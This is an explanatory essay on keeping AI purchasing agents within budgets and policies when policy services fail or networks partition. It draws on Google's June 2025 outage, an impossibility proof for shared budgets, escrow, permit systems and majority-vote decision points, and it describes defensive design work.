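On 12 June 2025, a failure in a policy service disrupted Google Cloud around the world. According to Google's incident report, the service was Service Control, which checks requests to Google's APIs against policies and quotas. It runs separately in each region, with a regional database of rules.

On 29 May, Google had added code for a new kind of quota check. Engineers released it region by region, but no existing policy used the new check, so the faulty part never ran during the release. The policy change of 12 June contained blank fields, and Google's systems copied it to every region within seconds. The new code couldn't handle blank fields, so Service Control crashed, restarted, read the same data and crashed again, in all regions at once.

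Google's engineers identified the cause within ten minutes and finished switching off the new check within 40 minutes. Smaller regions recovered first. In the large region us-central1, the restarting programs overloaded the database they all read from because they had no randomised delay between attempts. Recovery there took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes, nearly four times the downtime that 99.9% availability allows in a month. The outage also affected the system behind Google's public status page, so the first notice appeared about an hour late.

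Google promised to divide Service Control into isolated parts that fail open, so that a failed check would no longer stop requests. It also promised to spread global data changes gradually, to put changes to critical programs behind switches that are off by default, and to make sure its systems use randomised delays when they retry.

Failing open is reasonable for a quota, because a few hours of excess use do limited damage, but it would be a poor general rule for payments. The promise to isolate the parts applies more widely, because a problem with one policy's data brought down the whole decision point. Regional copies offered no protection because they all received the same data.

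### Why isolated agents cannot share the last credit

A partition is a harder problem, because both sides may be working correctly. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, prove that no protocol can satisfy both of two reasonable demands on a shared budget during a partition.

Suppose that the team has spent 9 of its 10 credits when the network fails. Each purchasing agent can still reach its own decision point and the bank, but the decision points can't exchange messages. Both know that 1 credit is left, and nobody has assigned it to either agent. The company wants:

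- each agent to be able to spend the credit while cut off, with approval based only on its own side's records;
- at most one payment to use the credit, whatever happens.

The network can delay messages for any length of time, so neither decision point can infer from silence that the other side is idle. Now compare three possible runs:

| Run | Who asks to pay 1 credit | Decision point 1 | Decision point 2 | Team's spending |
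|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Agent 1 | approves | receives no request | 10 |
| B | Agent 2 | receives no request | approves | 10 |
| C | Both | approves, as in A | approves, as in B | 11 |

The first demand requires the approvals in runs A and B. In run C, decision point 1 has received the same information as in run A, so it must make the same decision. Likewise, decision point 2 must make the same decision as in run B. Both therefore approve, and the team exceeds its limit.

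The result holds even if nothing crashes, no disk is faulty and every agent is honest. Better models or faster servers wouldn't change it, because the missing information is on the other side of the partition. Random choices don't help either. If each decision point approved with probability one half, both would approve in a quarter of the cases where both agents ask, and an agent that asked alone would be refused half the time.

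The company therefore has to give up one of the demands. It can refuse payments during a partition, or it can accept a possible overspend. If $k$ isolated groups each believe that $r$ credits are left, they can exceed the limit by up to

$$(k-1)\,r.$$

If each isolated agent can spend the full remaining balance without reaching the policy service, two agents with 1 credit left between them can overspend by 1 credit, which the company may find tolerable. Thirty agents with 5 credits left between them can overspend by 145.

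### How this relates to the CAP theorem

The result resembles the CAP theorem, which Brewer conjectured and Gilbert and Lynch proved. According to the theorem, no distributed system can guarantee consistency, availability and partition tolerance all at once. Galmiche, Lang and Pym (2024), in *Minimalistic System Modelling*, define these properties informally. Consistency means that all clients see the same data at the same time, availability means that every request gets a response other than an error, and partition tolerance means that the service continues when connections between its components fail.

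A company can't choose whether its network will fail, so its practical choice is between consistency and availability while a partition lasts. The common summary of the theorem as a choice of two properties out of three is misleading because it suggests that partitions are optional. In the purchasing example, a refusal gives up availability.

Zhu and Wang describe their result as an application-specific consequence of such limits. A budget is easier to protect than consistency in general, because the two sides don't need to agree on how much the team has spent. They only need to keep the total below 10 credits. How much a partition matters therefore depends on the rule:

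| Rule | Can an isolated decision point apply it? |
|---|---|
| No single payment above 10 credits | Yes, because the request contains the amount |
| A manager must have approved the supplier, and approvals are permanent | Yes, if it has a copy of the approval; otherwise it may refuse needlessly |
| No payment to a supplier on the fraud list | Only as the list stood at the last update |
| No more than 10 credits a day for the team | Only if the team has divided the budget beforehand |

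Old information about a permanent approval is still correct, but a record that a supplier is not on the fraud list, or that a credit is unspent, may no longer be true.

### Assigning the budget in advance

The proof assumes that the last credit has not been assigned to either agent. If the company had assigned it to agent 1 that morning, agent 1 could have spent it during the partition, and agent 2's decision point would have refused agent 2's request. If each agent started the day with 5 credits of its own, neither would need to contact the other, and the team could not exceed 10. Databases have long used this method, called escrow, to keep totals within limits.

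Splitting a budget between agents can leave part of it unused even when one agent needs more. Suppose agent 1 needs 8 credits today and agent 2 needs 1. A shared budget of 10 would cover both, but if each agent holds 5, agent 1 has to stop after 5 and the team spends only 6 of the 9 credits it needs. Large payments make this worse. If every payment is 3 credits, a shared budget of 10 allows three payments, but two budgets of 5 allow only one each and leave 4 credits unused. If ten agents held 1 credit each, none of them could make even a payment of 2.

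Agents can transfer credits to each other while the network is working. In Zhu and Wang's protocol, the sender's side removes the credit from its budget before the receiver's side accepts it, and neither can spend it in between. If the network fails during that interval, the credit stays in transit until somebody can establish whether the receiver accepted it. Returning it to the sender after a timeout would be unsafe because the receiver may already have accepted it.

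The company can also reduce the waste by giving more credits to agents that usually spend more, keeping small emergency reserves of them in several places, and moving them before planned maintenance.

### The partition theorem and its tests

Zhu and Wang's partition theorem describes what a divided budget guarantees. Let $B$ be the total budget and $H_i$ the credits that side $i$ holds at any time during the partition. These include spent credits, credits set aside for a pending payment and credits whose payment has an unknown outcome. If neither side accepts a transfer from the other during the partition, then

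$$\sum_i H_i \le B,$$

and no side can hold more than it held when the network failed, plus any credits it had sent that the other side had not yet accepted.

Suppose side 1 has spent 2 credits and has 3 available, side 2 has spent 1 and has 3 available, and 1 credit is on its way from side 1 to side 2. Each side can spend its 3 available credits, which brings the team's total spending to 9, but the tenth credit cannot be spent until it arrives. Once a side has used up its own credits, it must refuse further payments, even if the other side has credits left.

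A lost reply can cause overspending even when the budget is divided among agents. Suppose two agents have 1 credit each, and agent 2 spends its own. Agent 1 sends a payment, but the reply is lost. The system treats the payment as failed and gives agent 1's credit to agent 2, which spends it. Agent 1's payment then completes, so the agents have made three payments on a budget of two credits.

To prevent this, the protocol keeps a credit blocked until it has proof of the outcome. To release the credit, the gateway in front of the bank must certify that it never accepted the payment and install a fence that prevents it from accepting the payment later. If no proof ever arrives, an administrator can only leave the credit blocked or write it off.

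The partition theorem limits what each side may authorize. Keeping actual spending within that limit also requires complete mediation and a bank that never charges more than the amount set aside.

Zhu and Wang checked all 16,592 reachable states of a small model with two credits and two actors and found no violation. When they changed the model to refund credits after a timeout, the same check found a violation within a few steps. They also ran ten scenarios with real programs, one keeping the budget and one acting as the gateway, and killed a program nine times at critical moments. An independent checker found no violation in these scenarios, but it detected the overspend in a version with timeout refunds.

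None of the ten scenarios put a network partition between two agents with their own budgets, and the programs could not transfer credits between budgets. The tests therefore support the handling of crashes and lost replies, but the guarantee for partitions depends mainly on the proof.

### Missing inputs in Faramesh and Agent-ZTA

A decision point can also be running and reachable but lack a fact it needs. Two recent designs handle this differently. In *Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026), every action needs a signed permit before it can run. The system denies by default if the policy is missing, the context is unavailable or a component fails, though the paper also describes deferring the action as a possible outcome. *Agent-ZTA* (Khan and Syed, 2026) is more specific about which missing facts matter, with a policy that lists the records each operation requires and sets an age limit for each record.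 A record that is absent, unverifiable or too old counts as "unavailable", never as normal, and by default the system denies any protected operation that requires it.

| | Faramesh | Agent-ZTA |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the rule | Missing policy, unavailable context or system failure | A required record that is absent, unverifiable or too old |
| Default outcome | Deny or defer | Deny |
| Evidence | 200 of 200 simulated failures ended in a denial or deferral | Worked examples, no measurements |

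In one of Khan and Syed's examples, an agent may read and write on behalf of a chain of other agents. The policy requires a current security record for the first agent in the chain before a write, but not before a read, so the last agent can still read if that record is missing. In the purchasing example, an agent that had lost contact with the security service could still compare prices but couldn't pay, which would let more work continue than stopping the agent altogether.

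The list of required records is the weak point. If a policy writer forgets to make payments depend on the first agent's condition, a missing record won't block them, and the system in practice fails open. Khan and Syed acknowledge that rules of this kind can be too narrow, and that strict limits reduce availability. The age limits also have to match the rate of updates. If a record arrives once a minute and expires after 30 seconds, the system will deny operations about half the time even when nothing is broken.

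Fatmi handles old information differently. Each permit includes the policy version and a digest of the system's state, and the component that runs the action rejects a permit that doesn't match. In the tests, all 50,000 attempts to use an outdated policy failed.

Another result is harder to reconcile with a system that always fails closed. Fatmi defines "coverage" as 1 minus the share of attempts in which an action ran without a valid permit, and reports 0.9993 in normal operation. By that definition, about 7 attempts in 10,000 got through, although none of the deliberate bypass attempts listed in the paper succeeded. Fatmi attributes the gap to injected faults and malformed requests, but a system that fails closed should refuse in exactly those cases.

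### Working with reduced permissions

A company can let its agents continue with fewer permissions instead of stopping all work or permitting everything. The simplest way to prepare is to store a copy of the rules at each enforcement point and have the mesh's control plane update it while the network works. Each copy needs an age limit. With a limit of 15 minutes, a ten-minute outage would not interrupt the agents, and a 43-minute outage would stop them for about 28 minutes. But a new prohibition could take up to 15 minutes to reach an isolated enforcement point. The limit should run from when the source last confirmed the data, because a copy that arrives late is already old.

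Different data need different age limits. A copy of spending caps that change twice a year could stay valid for a day, while a fraud list might need an update every five minutes. A copy of the team's remaining budget is unsafe at any age, since another agent could spend the money a second later. Zhu and Wang therefore require an agent that has run out of its own credits to get a transfer or accept a refusal, and never to rely on an old total.

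What an agent may do during an outage should also depend on whether anyone can undo it:

| Action | During an outage |
|---|---|
| Compare prices in a public catalogue | Allow and record |
| Draft an order | Allow, but don't send it |
| Place an order that the supplier lets the company cancel | Allow up to a small limit |
| Pay a known supplier | Allow only from the agent's own credits |
| Pay a new supplier | Wait for the decision point |
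| Open a confidential file | Wait for the decision point |

The last row is easy to get wrong because reading a file doesn't change it. But once an agent has shared what it read, nobody can undo the disclosure.

Waiting actions need a queue with an expiry time. When the decision point returns, it should check each action again. The queue should release them gradually, with random delays, or a 43-minute outage could end with hundreds of simultaneous requests and a second failure like the one in us-central1.

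The queue also has to recognise repeated requests, because agents tend to retry when nothing happens. Faramesh converts equivalent requests into one standard form, and in Fatmi's test, one million copies of the same request led to no double execution. However, two genuine payments of the same amount to the same supplier could look like a retry unless each request includes its invoice number.

If a blocked action returns only "denied", an agent may look for another supplier or tool. If it returns a notice that the policy service is unavailable, with a time to try again, the agent can work on something else.

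### Several decision points and a majority vote

A company can also use several decision points and require a majority to agree. Nazir, Rehmani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Centralized Policy Decision Points*, built such a system, SPEAR-Q, for medical data. Each decision node evaluates the policy attached to a record, using its own information about context, consent and risk, and signs its answer. A separate verifier releases the record only if a strict majority of all nodes permits it. With $n$ nodes, the required number is

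$$q = \left\lfloor \frac{n}{2} \right\rfloor + 1.$$

With five nodes, three have to agree, so the system can still decide when two are down. If each node is available 99.9% of the time and failures are independent, three or more are down together in only about one in 100 million checks. The majority rule also protects against compromised nodes, since two that falsely approve a request can't release anything on their own.

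If a partition leaves three nodes on one side and two on the other, only a verifier that can reach the three can get a permit. Requests on the other side fail closed, as expected from the CAP theorem. An even number of nodes is less useful because four nodes, for example, can split evenly and leave neither side with a majority.

In the tests by Nazir and colleagues, all 9,000 performance requests finished without an execution failure or timeout. The system refused access when too few nodes were reachable, and it never released a record when fewer nodes than the required majority gave false approvals. Latency rose as they added nodes and simultaneous requests, and throughput levelled off. The workload came from hospital data and did not include AI agents.

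Unlike releasing a medical record, a payment uses up part of a budget, so the nodes would also have to record which credits they had already reserved. Any two majorities of the same five nodes share at least one node, which could then reject an attempt to reserve the same credit twice. A majority vote doesn't protect against a fault that all the nodes share. If all five received the same malformed policy, they could crash together, as Google's regional copies did.

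### Emergency overrides

Some actions can't wait for the network and don't fit into a budget assigned in advance. The company can let a named person approve a single such action without the decision point. Hospitals call this break-glass access, after the glass people break to set off a fire alarm. The impossibility proof shows that the system must either refuse to spend the last credit or risk overspending, and an override lets an accountable person make that choice.

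Like any other approval, an override should cover one exact action and expire soon, and the agent must not be able to approve its own override. The enforcement point should store a record of the override locally, count the payment against the budget once the connection returns, and send the record to someone other than the approver for review.

The override also has to work when everything else has failed. If the manager has to log in through the service that is down, the override is useless, just as Google's status page was for most of the first hour. The company should test the override during a planned outage. Reviewers should look for patterns in its use as well as single mistakes. If most overrides are for routine payments, the agents probably need larger budgets of their own.
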